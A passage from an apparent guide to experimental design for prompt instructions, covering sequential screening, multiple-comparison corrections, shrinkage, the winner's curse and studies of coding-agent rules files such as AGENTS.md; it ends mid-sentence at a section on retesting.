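Sequential experiments use early results to decide which instructions to test next. *Sequential bifurcation* tests instructions in groups, discards any group without an effect, and splits the others in two. Bettonvil (1989), in *Sequential Bifurcation*, compares it to binary search. The method can be very efficient for computer simulations. Kleijnen, in *Factor screening in simulation experiments*, describes a supply-chain simulation where testing 19 combinations was enough to reduce 92 factors to a shortlist of 10.

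The shop could use it to find the instructions that shorten replies.

| Instructions present | Replies under 100 words | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | |
| A to K | 85% | Some instruction has an effect |
| A to F | 85% | Discard G to K |
| A to C | 85% | Discard D to F |
| A and B | 85% | Discard C |
| A | 80% | A adds 60 points, B adds 5 |

This takes six prompts instead of the twelve in a one-factor-at-a-time design. But the method assumes that effects add up, which isn't true here because A and B are redundant. If B came first in the list, B would get the 60 points and A would get the 5.

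The remedy Woods and Lewis describe is to test the mirror image of every prompt as well. The mirror image of the prompt with only A contains B to K. Like the reversed runs added to a Plackett–Burman design, the mirror images keep pairwise interactions from biasing the estimates, so A and B each get the correct main effect of 32.5 points. The search now takes ten prompts. If the original prompts and their mirror images give different effects, as they do here, the instructions interact.

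A more serious problem is that the experimenter must know the direction of every effect in advance. If one instruction raises the success rate by 3 points and another lowers it by 3, a group that contains both will seem to have no effect. The shop can safely guess that instruction A shortens replies, but it can't safely guess whether A helps or hurts problem solving.

Sanchez, Wan and Lucas (2005), in *A Two-Phase Screening Procedure for Simulation Experiments*, tested how much this matters. When about half of the effects were negative, the method usually discarded the whole group at the first test, and it identified no important factors in 5,800 simulated experiments. They then ran a small fractional factorial first to estimate the signs, and searched the factors with positive and negative effects separately. The combined method found at least 99.6% of the large effects.

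Sanchez and colleagues used a version of bifurcation for noisy responses, which Wan, Ankenman and Nelson (2003) introduced in *Controlled Sequential Bifurcation*. The experimenter sets one threshold for effects too small to matter and a higher one for effects the search must not miss. At each step, the method starts with a few responses per prompt and collects more if the group's effect is unclear. It limits the risk of a false finding for each factor and guarantees a minimum power for each group it tests.

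That power applies to a single step, and the shop's search has to detect A in five tests. If each test has a 95% chance of detecting A and the tests are independent, all five detect it only 77% of the time. Bifurcation also reduces the number of prompts to test, but not the number of responses. To detect 3-point effects with fixed samples, the shop needs about 2,800 responses for each of the six prompts, or 16,800 in total. A balanced factorial design estimates all eleven main effects with 5,600 responses.

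### Eliminating instructions round by round

*Successive elimination* starts with all the factors and drops the least promising after each round. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (Han, Mylona and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated problem in which only 5 of 80 factors have an effect.

| Round | New runs | Factors confirmed | Factors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 64 |
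| 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In each round, Han and colleagues fit a Lasso regression and eliminate the factors with the lowest estimates. They keep confirmed factors at their better level in all later runs. This method found all five active factors in 49 runs, while a Plackett–Burman design for 80 factors would take 84. The method often keeps some useless factors when effects are weak, and the standard regression fails when interactions dominate.

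Eliminating an instruction reduces the number of responses needed if each instruction has its own comparison. In a factorial design, testing five instructions instead of eleven does not make the estimates more precise, but it makes interactions easier to separate from main effects. The remaining tests also use prompts closer to the one the shop will keep.

An experimenter can also choose follow-up runs to settle a specific question. In the eight-run fraction, D seemed to lower the share of short replies by 27.5 points, but the cause could equally have been the interaction AB, CG or EF. The shop can look for a prompt for which these explanations predict different results, such as one that includes C, E and H to K (which are in every version) but leaves out A, B, D, F and G. If AB is the cause, 20% of replies to this prompt will be short. If the cause is D, CG or EF, 47.5% will be. A hundred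 responses would be enough to tell whether AB is the cause, whereas reversing all the signs takes eight more prompts. Han and colleagues cite a method for choosing a set of follow-up runs by computer when a design has more factors than runs.

### Adaptive or fixed designs

The strongest results for adaptive designs come from problems with few important factors and little random error, but language model responses are much noisier. In the simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, searches among 127 factors took more than 3,000 runs on average, although the initial fractional factorial took only 128. Using the variance formula 4σ²/N, those 128 runs alone would estimate each effect with a standard error of about 0.18, and the search only had to distinguish effects of 2 from effects of 4. Most of the additional runs were therefore unnecessary. About 60% of the factors in these simulations mattered,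 which puts a method that discards groups of factors at a disadvantage.

Yu and colleagues give a more general argument for fixed designs. For a given number of responses, adapting the design can give more information about one combination of effects only by giving less about another. If the experimenter doesn't know which effects matter, a balanced design gives the best worst-case guarantee. In their simulation, the adaptive designs had about two and a half times the squared error of the balanced one. But Yu and colleagues also show that an experimenter who already knows which effect to test does best by concentrating on it, as in a leave-one-out test of A.

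A fixed design also protects better against changes in the model during the experiment, because every batch contains the same prompts. In an adaptive experiment, later batches contain different prompts, so the analysis has to correct for the batch, as Han and colleagues do.

The shop can keep its design fixed and still stop early. Shen and Wan (2009), in *Controlled sequential factorial design for simulation factor screening*, combine a factorial design with a sequential test for each factor. They recommend this for a moderate number of factors and large random variation, conditions that fit the shop's test of eleven instructions well. The shop would repeat a balanced set of prompts in batches until it has an answer for every instruction.

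### Stopping when more data cost too much

Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the effect before the test, and update it as data arrive. The software Pilditch developed at the UK AI Security Institute stops testing when the range of likely values is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points. In nine trial evaluations, it used 57% to 97% fewer responses than planned, and the scores differed from the full results by at most 2.2 points. The size of the reduction depends on how many responses were originally planned. For success rates below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the range by five before checking whether it is narrow enough.

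This rule depends on precision but not on cost. A different Bayesian rule stops when another batch would cost more than it is worth, and a batch is worth something only if its results might change the decision.

Suppose the shop expects 100,000 conversations before it next revises the prompt, values each additional solved problem at $1, and pays 5 cents for each test response. Before the test, it assumes the effect of deleting A has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points.

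| | After 100 messages | After 500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain from deleting A (points) | 3.0 ± 4.6 | 2.5 ± 2.0 |
| Estimate combined with the prior (points) | 0.9 ± 2.5 | 1.7 ± 1.7 |
| Chance that 400 more messages would reverse the decision | 31% | 4.5% |
| Expected value of 400 more messages | $375 | $19 |
| Cost of 400 more messages (800 responses) | $40 | $40 |

After 100 messages the shop should continue, because another 400 would raise the expected share of solved problems by 0.375 percentage points, or 375 conversations. After 500 it should stop and delete A, because even 1,600 more messages would be worth only about $76 and would cost $160.

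The measured gain at that point is not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and deleting A still has a 16% chance of doing harm. The shop stops anyway because any harm is likely to be small. A mistake with K, the crisis-line instruction, would do far more harm, so the shop would need much more data to stop under the same rule. The decision depends on the prior and the dollar values, and the rule doesn't limit false findings to 5%. A team that needs that guarantee can calculate an e-value from the same responses.

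## Multiple comparisons

If the shop tests eleven instructions on five responses in three models, it runs 165 significance tests. Even if no instruction has any effect, about eight of the 165 p-values will fall below 0.05. Sequential methods solve the similar problem of checking a single test repeatedly, but they don't solve this one, because each test here has its own hypothesis.

Related tests produce the same expected number of false findings as independent tests, but their false findings tend to occur together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of four equally good models, compared in six pairs. The chance of at least one false finding would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but it was about 19% in a simulation. The shop's five responses are all measured on the same replies, so an unlucky sample can make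 an instruction look harmful on several of them at once.

### Which tests belong together

A *family* is a set of tests for which the experimenter wants a joint limit on false findings. The simplest correction makes the threshold for each test stricter as the family grows, from a p-value below 0.0045 with eleven tests to one below 0.0003 with 165.

A family should include every comparison the experimenter made, even those left out of the write-up. *evalci* (2026) highlights eight pairs of models with adjacent ranks but corrects for all 36 pairs among its nine models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that experimenters should declare families before they see any p-values. Otherwise they could choose whichever family gives the result they want.

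When an experiment measures several responses, the shop can choose one, such as problems solved, as the basis for its decisions and treat the eleven tests on it as a family. The other 44 tests in each model then serve as warnings about side effects. If the shop would change the prompt because of a warning alone, those tests need a correction too.

With several models, which tests belong in the same family depends on the claim. If each model has its own prompt, a mistake about one doesn't affect the others, so each model can have its own family. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses a separate family of 20 tests for each combination of model and prompt level. But if the claim is that E ("Cite the relevant policy page") helps in at least one of three models, a false positive in any of the three tests would support it, so those tests belong in one family. The claim that E helps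 in all three needs no correction if the shop requires a significant result in each, because a model where E does nothing has only a 5% chance of producing one.

Even when each family of tests is corrected separately, the risk of a false finding accumulates across families. With fifteen independent families, one for each combination of response and model, and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false finding is 54%. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) did not correct jointly across its nine domains, models and metrics, so it treats patterns across domains as only descriptive.

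Adding tests to a family later changes its earlier results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) avoids this by putting an additional system's 27 comparisons in a separate family. This is reasonable once, but a team that does it for every prompt edit in a year has no overall limit on false findings.

### Three corrections on one list

The next table shows invented results for one outcome, problems solved, in one model. The imagined experiment has a balanced factorial design and 6,400 responses, so each main effect has a standard error of 1 point.

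| Rank | Instruction | Effect (points) | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | +4.40 | 0.00001 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | C | +3.10 | 0.0019 | 0.0050 | 0.0091 |
| 3 | J | +2.80 | 0.0051 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| 4 | E | +2.35 | 0.0188 | 0.0063 | 0.0182 |
| 5 | H | −2.30 | 0.0214 | 0.0071 | 0.0227 |
| 6 | G | +2.10 | 0.0357 | 0.0083 | 0.0273 |
| 7 | D | −1.40 | 0.16 | 0.0100 | 0.0318 |
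| 8 | B | +0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0125 | 0.0364 |
| 9 | A | −0.50 | 0.62 | 0.0167 | 0.0409 |
| 10 | F | +0.20 | 0.84 | 0.0250 | 0.0455 |
| 11 | K | −0.10 | 0.92 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the shop would declare six instructions active: I, C, J, E, H and G.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here eleven, and uses the result, 0.0045, as the threshold for each. Only I and C pass. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives the short proof. Each instruction without an effect has at most a 0.05/11 chance of a false finding, and there are at most eleven such instructions, so the chance of at least one false finding, called the *family-wise error rate*, is at most 5%. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent.

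*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee with less strict thresholds. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Instructions I, C and J pass, and E fails. The thresholds can relax because a false positive can occur only when the method reaches an instruction with no effect. If six instructions have no effect, at least six tests remain when the method reaches the first of them, so the threshold is at most 0.05/6. Holm's method always finds everything that Bonferroni finds, so there is little reason besides simplicity to prefer Bonferroni.

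The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of declared findings that are false. It compares the p-value at rank k with the threshold k × 0.05/11, finds the last rank that passes, and counts everything up to that rank as active. Here the last is H, at rank 5, so I, C, J, E and H count as active. E is included even though its p-value is slightly above its own threshold.

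The 5% is an average over repeated experiments, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of these five findings are false. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) interprets it as a limit on the expected number of false findings among those actually declared, which is a little stronger than the method provides.

Benjamini–Hochberg also requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11, or about 3. Only I and C would then pass. In a balanced factorial, the estimated main effects are nearly uncorrelated, so the shop can use the ordinary version. One-factor-at-a-time comparisons are correlated because they all share the complete prompt.

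*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared eleven strategies on simulated evaluations with up to 20 conditions. With pass-or-fail responses, Bonferroni separated the best condition from all the others 21.0% of the time, Holm 21.9% and Benjamini–Hochberg 26.0%. Bonferroni and Holm, which both limit the chance of any false positive, differed much less from each other than from Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences found. None of these methods protects against a biased grader.

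### Any false finding, or a small share of them

Limiting the family-wise error rate is right when a single false finding would do damage. For example, xAI blamed three lines for Grok's hateful posts, and other developers may act on each of those claims. Limiting the false discovery rate suits screening, where a second experiment will test every finding and a few false ones only waste some responses.

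The difference also matters when somebody picks one finding from the list. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that, with family-wise control, a reader can pick any item from the declared set for any reason, and the chance of error is still at most 5%. Controlling the false discovery rate gives no such protection. If a manager picks the most surprising of the five instructions, perhaps the harmful ban on bullet lists (H), it may well be the false one.

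An experimenter can also manipulate the false discovery rate, deliberately or by accident, by adding tests with obvious results. Suppose the shop adds eleven compliance tests to the same family, all with tiny p-values. G ("Apologize once") then moves from rank 6 of 11 to rank 17 of 22, which raises its threshold from 0.027 to 0.039 and makes it a finding, even though its p-value hasn't changed. Compliance and outcome measures should therefore be in separate families.

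### Planned order and interactions

In *fixed-sequence testing*, the experimenter ranks the hypotheses before seeing the data, tests each in order at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. Farzaneh and Simeone prove that this limits the family-wise error rate to 5%, because a false positive can occur only if the first hypothesis without a real effect passes its test. With the order I, C, E, J, A, the shop would have declared the first four active, one more than with Holm, but it would have found none if it had started with A.

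Eleven instructions have 55 pairwise interactions, and testing them along with the 11 main effects would lower the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0008, which only instruction I passes. The shop can instead test main effects first, then test only the interactions among instructions with significant main effects. Holm's method found three such instructions, which form only three pairs. In a balanced full factorial, the estimates of main effects and interactions are nearly independent, so choosing pairs this way doesn't bias the second set of tests. If each stage has a 5% limit, the overall risk of at least one false positive can reach 10%, so a shop that wants 5% overall has to split it between the stages.

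This procedure would never test the interaction between A and I, because A's main effect is close to zero. The shop should therefore treat the four pairs it suspected in advance as a separate family. In the earlier example, the interaction was −1.5 points. With a standard error of 1 point, the shop would detect it only 16% of the time in a family of four, and only 3% of the time in a family of 55.

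### A year of prompt edits

A team that tests prompt edits throughout the year doesn't know how many tests there will be, so it can't divide 0.05 among them. *Online* testing methods set each test's significance threshold using only past results. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) traces the idea to *alpha-investing*, in which the experimenter starts with an allowance for errors, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it after each significant result.

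One such method is LORD. In the version labeled LORD 2 in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), the team divides a starting budget into shrinking shares, one for each future test. Every finding adds a new budget, which the team divides among the later tests in the same way. The table uses budgets of 0.025, split into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1.

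| Edit | Threshold if there are no findings | Threshold if edit 2 is the only finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0146 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.0054 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

If a team's edits seldom help, its significance thresholds will soon become so strict that almost no edit can pass. A related method, SAFFRON, loses none of its budget on tests whose p-values fall below a chosen cutoff. According to *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), SAFFRON can make more findings than an improved version of LORD when a good share of the effects are real and strong.

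The usual guarantees for the false discovery rate require independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to positive dependence among nearby tests. If the team tests all of the year's edits on the same 500 messages, every result depends on those messages, and it is unclear whether either condition holds. Replacing the messages regularly would bring the tests closer to meeting these conditions.

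### Does correction protect the prompt's owner?

The argument for correction has four premises:

1. The owner acts on findings by keeping, deleting or rewriting instructions.
2. Acting on a false finding is costly.
3. At a fixed threshold, more tests produce more false findings.
4. The data that produced a false finding can't reveal that it is false.

An owner who runs many tests should therefore demand stronger evidence from each one. The first and last premises are hard to dispute, but the third assumes that many instructions have no effect. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) reject that assumption for most social research, because real effects are hardly ever exactly zero. They worry more about getting the sign or size of an effect wrong. The assumption probably holds for some prompt instructions but not others, since one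 like F ("Reply in the customer's language") may do practically nothing.

The second premise is the weakest. If an instruction doesn't affect how many problems the model solves, keeping it uses a few tokens and deleting it doesn't reduce the number solved. A false finding becomes harmful when people build on it, for instance by copying the instruction into twenty other prompts or spending a week rewriting it.

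Missed effects can do much more harm. Suppose five of the eleven instructions each raise the success rate by 2 points, the other six do nothing, and the effects add up. The shop deletes every instruction without a significant effect.

| | No correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Useless instructions kept (average) | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Useful instructions deleted (average) | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Loss in success rate (points) | 4.8 | 8.0 |

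With the Bonferroni correction, the shop keeps about a quarter of a useless line fewer on average, but the share of problems solved falls by 3.2 percentage points. A larger experiment can restore the lost statistical power. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons requires 2.11 times as many items. By the same formula, 11 tests require 1.7 times as many and 165 tests require 2.5 times as many.

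The underlying mistake is to treat a non-significant result as a reason to delete an instruction. Yu and colleagues reversed the null hypothesis, so a significant result means that the effect is small. Correcting for eleven tests then protects the owner by making wrongful deletions rarer.

### Partial pooling

Gelman and colleagues propose replacing corrections with a hierarchical model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution. Corrections leave each estimate where it is and demand more evidence. The model instead moves every estimate toward the group's average, which is called *partial pooling* or *shrinkage*. If the average is μ, the true effects have variance τ² and each estimate has standard error s, then

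pooled estimate = μ + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (estimate − μ)

In the shop's list, the eleven estimates average 1.05 points and have a variance of 4.30. Random error accounts for 1.00 of this, which leaves 3.30 for τ². The fraction is 3.30/4.30 = 0.77, so each estimate moves 23% of the way toward 1.05.

| Instruction | Original estimate | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | +4.40 | +3.6 | 1.9 to 5.3 |
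| E | +2.35 | +2.0 | 0.3 to 3.8 |
| G | +2.10 | +1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| H | −2.30 | −1.5 | −3.2 to 0.2 |

These intervals are slightly too narrow because they don't include the uncertainty in μ and τ². With a quarter as many responses, s would be 2 points, and the same τ² would reduce I's estimate to 2.6.

Benjamini–Hochberg declared H active but not G, whereas pooling favors G over H. Pooling moves H's estimated effect toward zero because most of the other instructions seem to help, which makes a harmful one less plausible. This is reasonable if the eleven instructions are similar enough that the effect of one is evidence about the effects of the others. If the shop thinks formatting rules are a different kind of instruction, it should give them their own average. K's effect on messages that mention self-harm shouldn't be pooled with any of these.

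Gelman and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on coaching programs at eight schools, where true differences were small compared with the random error. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of all their significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. Gelman and colleagues write that shrinkage doesn't reduce the power to detect true differences as many corrections do, but power fell substantially in their second simulation, which had larger effects. The share of comparisons that were significant fell from 12% with ordinary tests to 3% with the hierarchical model, while the share of those with the right sign rose from 86% to 96%.

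Pooling helps with multiple comparisons only for the estimates that the model pools. *Generics in science communication* (2026) omits corrections partly because its models include random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. These shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but not the average difference between two groups of readers. Similarly, if a shop pools its customer messages but estimates each instruction separately, the pooling won't shrink the estimates for the instructions.

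### The winner's curse

The largest estimated effects usually reflect chance as well as real effects, so they tend to be too high. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Even if none of the eleven instructions did anything, the best one would appear to add about 1.6 points on average.

Stricter thresholds make the exaggeration worse. Suppose an instruction truly adds 2 points, measured with a standard error of 1. Its estimate averages 2.8 points when it passes the ordinary 5% test and 3.4 when it passes the Bonferroni threshold for eleven tests, because only samples with larger upward errors pass the stricter threshold. Partial pooling counteracts this by shrinking the estimates, provided its model of the effects is about right.

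Choosing the best of several complete prompts has the same problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues studied it in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), using eleven open models and two automatic prompt-search methods on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was higher than a reference score by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and search method.

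Those figures overstate the winner's curse. The reference is the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt at random, with slightly better odds for higher scores. A prompt that scores 40% is only about 5% more likely to be picked than one that scores 35%, so the reference is close to the average score of all the shortlisted prompts. The winner may really be better than that average, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can include such differences between rules. Another of their methods gives a more informative comparison by repeatedly choosing a winner on some of the questions and scoring it on the rest. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's original score in all four combinations of subject and search method. An exaggeration of that size could still make a new prompt look better than the old one when it isn't.

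The remedy is to measure the chosen instruction or prompt again on items that were not used to choose it. Collecting new responses to the old messages is not enough, because its lead may be due to the particular messages in the first test. The shop could hold back 500 of its messages, choose a prompt using the others, and then compare it with the current prompt on those 500. If it uses that result to choose among several prompts, it needs new messages for the next estimate.

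## Whether a result holds for other models, tasks and versions

Measuring an instruction again on new messages guards against mistaking luck for an effect, but it still tests only the same model in the same software. An effect of 3 points in that setup may be zero or negative in another. An *instruction-by-model interaction* exists when an instruction has different effects in different models. An instruction's effect can also depend on the kind of task or the surrounding software.

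To look for such an interaction, the shop has to test the difference between the instruction's effects in the two models, as it does for interactions between instructions. Comparing p-values is a poor substitute. Suppose E ("Cite the relevant policy page") raises the share of solved problems by 3.0 points in one model and 1.5 points in another, each with a standard error of 1.4. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.28, so E seems to work in only one model. But the two effects differ by 1.5 points with a standard error of 2.0, so the difference could easily be chance.

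A coding agent runs inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its system prompt and tools and decides what stays in the model's context. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses. One harness, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. In general, though, switching the harness changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one, so Liu and Han recommend reporting a rerun next to every comparison.

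### A fixed list of tasks or a sample

An experimenter can treat the test items as a fixed list, but the result then applies only to those items. The only random error comes from the model's sampling, and enough repeats can make it as small as needed. This is enough to check whether a new prompt still handles 100 known complaints. To draw a conclusion about future customers, the experimenter has to treat the items as a sample, and the error then again includes σ²_d, the variation in the effect between items.

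With the shop's earlier variances, 100 messages with 20 responses per prompt give a standard error of 1.0 point for the fixed list and 1.4 points for the wider population. If the effect varied more between messages (σ²_d = 0.05), the standard error would stay at 1.0 point for the fixed list but rise to 2.4 points for the wider population. The data could then be enough to show that A hurts on these 100 messages, but not that it hurts on customer messages in general.

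A sample also gives no evidence about populations it didn't come from. Coding tasks usually come from a few repositories (folders that hold a project's code). In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent solved 53% of its runs in its best repository and none in three others. A change that helps in a single repository can noticeably raise the total, so the experiment's rule for accepting a change counts repositories and treats each as a cluster.

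An average also depends on the mix of tasks. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared two harnesses with the same Opus model on 80 tasks and found an average difference of −1.25 points. The difference was −9.0 points on the 61 repository tasks and +23.7 points on the 19 programming-contest tasks. If half the tasks had come from contests, the average would have been about +7. A developer can estimate the average for their own work by weighting the two differences by their own mix of tasks.

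Models are harder to sample than tasks. A team that tests three current models is working from a fixed list, and the next release isn't a random draw from the same population, because its developer will have trained it differently.

### Three experiments on rules files

Rules files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, are a good test case because several researchers have compared the same agent with and without one. Most of these experiments test the whole file at once, so they measure the combined effect of its instructions, not the effect of each line.

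*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) tested four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small Qwen3 model. The agents worked on 300 tasks from 11 popular Python repositories that had no rules files, so the agents wrote them, and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written one. Each agent tried each task once per condition.

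| Author of the file | Tasks | Change in tasks solved (points) | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 300 | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| Agent | 138 | −2 | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers | 138 | +2.4 | 0.21 | about +19% |

The agents generally followed the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. The effect on success is less clear. The gain of 2.4 points had a p-value of 0.21, which implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the true effect of the developers' files may be anywhere from a slight loss to a gain of about 6 points.

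*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reports a smaller experiment. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python repositories. The agents attempted each task with no rules file, with the whole file in the prompt, and with reference pages they could consult on demand. Three repeats per condition gave 288 scored runs.

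| Agent | No file | Whole file | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is significant. Khatri estimates that they are at most 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. But Khatri's simulation found that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The bounds look tight because the agents always passed or always failed most of the tasks, whatever the condition. They describe these tasks reasonably well, but 17 tasks from three repositories are too few to bound the effect on coding work in general.

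Khatri also read the runs that had almost passed and found that the agents had made mistakes in design or detail that no fact in the rules file would have prevented. One file, which included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to change how Claude Code worked. With that file in its prompt, the agent ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7. This comparison covers only a handful of tasks, so the difference may be due to chance.

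In November, Dhuri gave four agents the same 278-word rules file (*Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, 2026). The agents worked on small repositories that Dhuri had built, each with hidden tests, and ran once in each condition. A neutral file of about the same length contained no rule that a test could check.

| Agent | Repositories | No file | Rules file | Neutral file | Paired change with rules file (points) |
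|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% | −1.4 (−5.8 to 2.1) |
| Codex CLI | 12 | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% | −31.2 (−53.2 to −11.3) |
| Gemini CLI | 12 | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 0.0 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 12 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% | −2.4 (−7.1 to 0.0) |

The percentages are shares of hidden tests passed, and the ranges are 95% intervals. All of Gemini CLI's matched pairs tied, but its averages differ slightly because they also include unmatched repositories.

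Codex CLI lost so much because of a single rule. The file required an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognize a repeated request, for any operation that a client might retry. It also told the agent to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI required the key even when a task didn't mention one, and the hidden tests never sent it. The other three agents implemented only what the task asked.

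Codex CLI's loss is about 30 points larger than Claude Code's, with a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The result with the neutral file makes length an unlikely cause. But the size of the loss depends on Dhuri's tests, which are based on one of two defensible readings of the file, and on mistakes that carried over from one step of a task to the next. The average change across all four agents, −7.7 points, is not representative of any of them.

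### Why the results disagree

Dhuri also lists earlier studies in which rules files improved task success, saved time or made no measurable difference. Some of these studies disagree because they measured different outcomes. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested whether agents would adopt a convention that the existing code contradicted. They produced working code that followed the convention in none of 60 attempts without guidance and in 59 of 60 with a written rule. But 238 of the experiment's 240 runs passed the functional tests, with or without guidance, so an experimenter who recorded only those tests would have concluded that the rule had no effect.

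The disagreement about cost is harder to resolve. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran Codex on 124 small code changes from ten repositories but didn't check whether the results were correct. With the developers' rules file, median running time fell by 28.6% and median output tokens by 16.6%, but median total tokens rose by 1.3%. The conflict with Gloaguen and colleagues therefore comes partly from the choice of measure.

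That can't be the whole explanation. Mean output fell by 20% in Lulla and colleagues' experiment, but in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens, which count as output. Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Codex and Claude, which counts against Khatri's suggestion that the studies disagree because one tested Codex and the other Claude. Task size is a more plausible explanation. Lulla and colleagues allowed changes of at most 100 lines, while the changes behind Gloaguen and colleagues' 138 tasks averaged 119 lines, and the largest was almost 2,000. Running both sets of tasks with one version of Codex would test this.

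The choice of tasks can also make a small effect look large. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested seven kinds of rules file with Claude Code and Opus 4.6 and found gains of 7 to 14 points. Files of randomly chosen rules did as well as curated ones. But the researchers had screened 500 tasks and kept 58 that the agent solved once or twice in three attempts. A 14-point gain on those 58 means eight more tasks solved, or 1.6 points on the full 500 if results on the other tasks didn't change. The results of Gloaguen and colleagues easily allow for an effect of that size.

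Even this gain is doubtful. None of the seven files gave a score significantly different from using no file, so Zhang and colleagues rely on all seven having scored higher, which would happen 0.8% of the time if each comparison were an independent coin toss. But the comparisons are not independent, because all seven use the same baseline, in which the agent solved 50% of the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues measured the baseline again, the average of three runs was 60.3%, and four of the seven files had scored below that.

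Choosing borderline tasks makes a test more sensitive, but a task that is borderline for one agent often isn't for another. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for exactly one of them. A list chosen for Codex may therefore contain mostly tasks that Claude Code always or never solves.

### Why Claude Code has a prompt for each model

Cat Wu told Willison that Claude Code now uses a different system prompt for each model. The newest models get a much shorter version, while older ones keep the full text. One instruction in the old prompt was to always verify changes to a user interface, which is good advice for a redesign but wastes time when the user wants one phrase replaced. The newest models can judge when a softer instruction applies, but older ones may need the blunt rule. Thariq Shihipar recalled that early models, perhaps of the Opus 4 generation,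 needed many examples, but that newer models were more creative without them.

Experiments that move prompts between models give mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model raised other models' accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings, lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which exchanged system prompts among eleven models, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened sets of examples usually still worked in other models, though one model's set failed in all five others. It measured whether outputs met the required constraints, so compliance may transfer more easily than accuracy.

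An old result can still serve as a starting estimate for a new model, with a larger error. Suppose removing A gained 3 points on the old model, with a standard error of 1, and past updates have typically changed an instruction's effect by about 2 points. The estimate for the new model is then 3 points with a standard error of √(1² + 2²), or 2.2, so there is a 9% chance that A now helps. If a test of 400 messages on the new model finds a gain of 1 point with a standard error of 2.3, combining the two results gives a gain of 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.6. The shop can estimate how much updates typically change an effect from instructions it has tested on several versions, after subtracting random error.

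### When to test again

The shop should retest an instruction when something that might interact with it changes:

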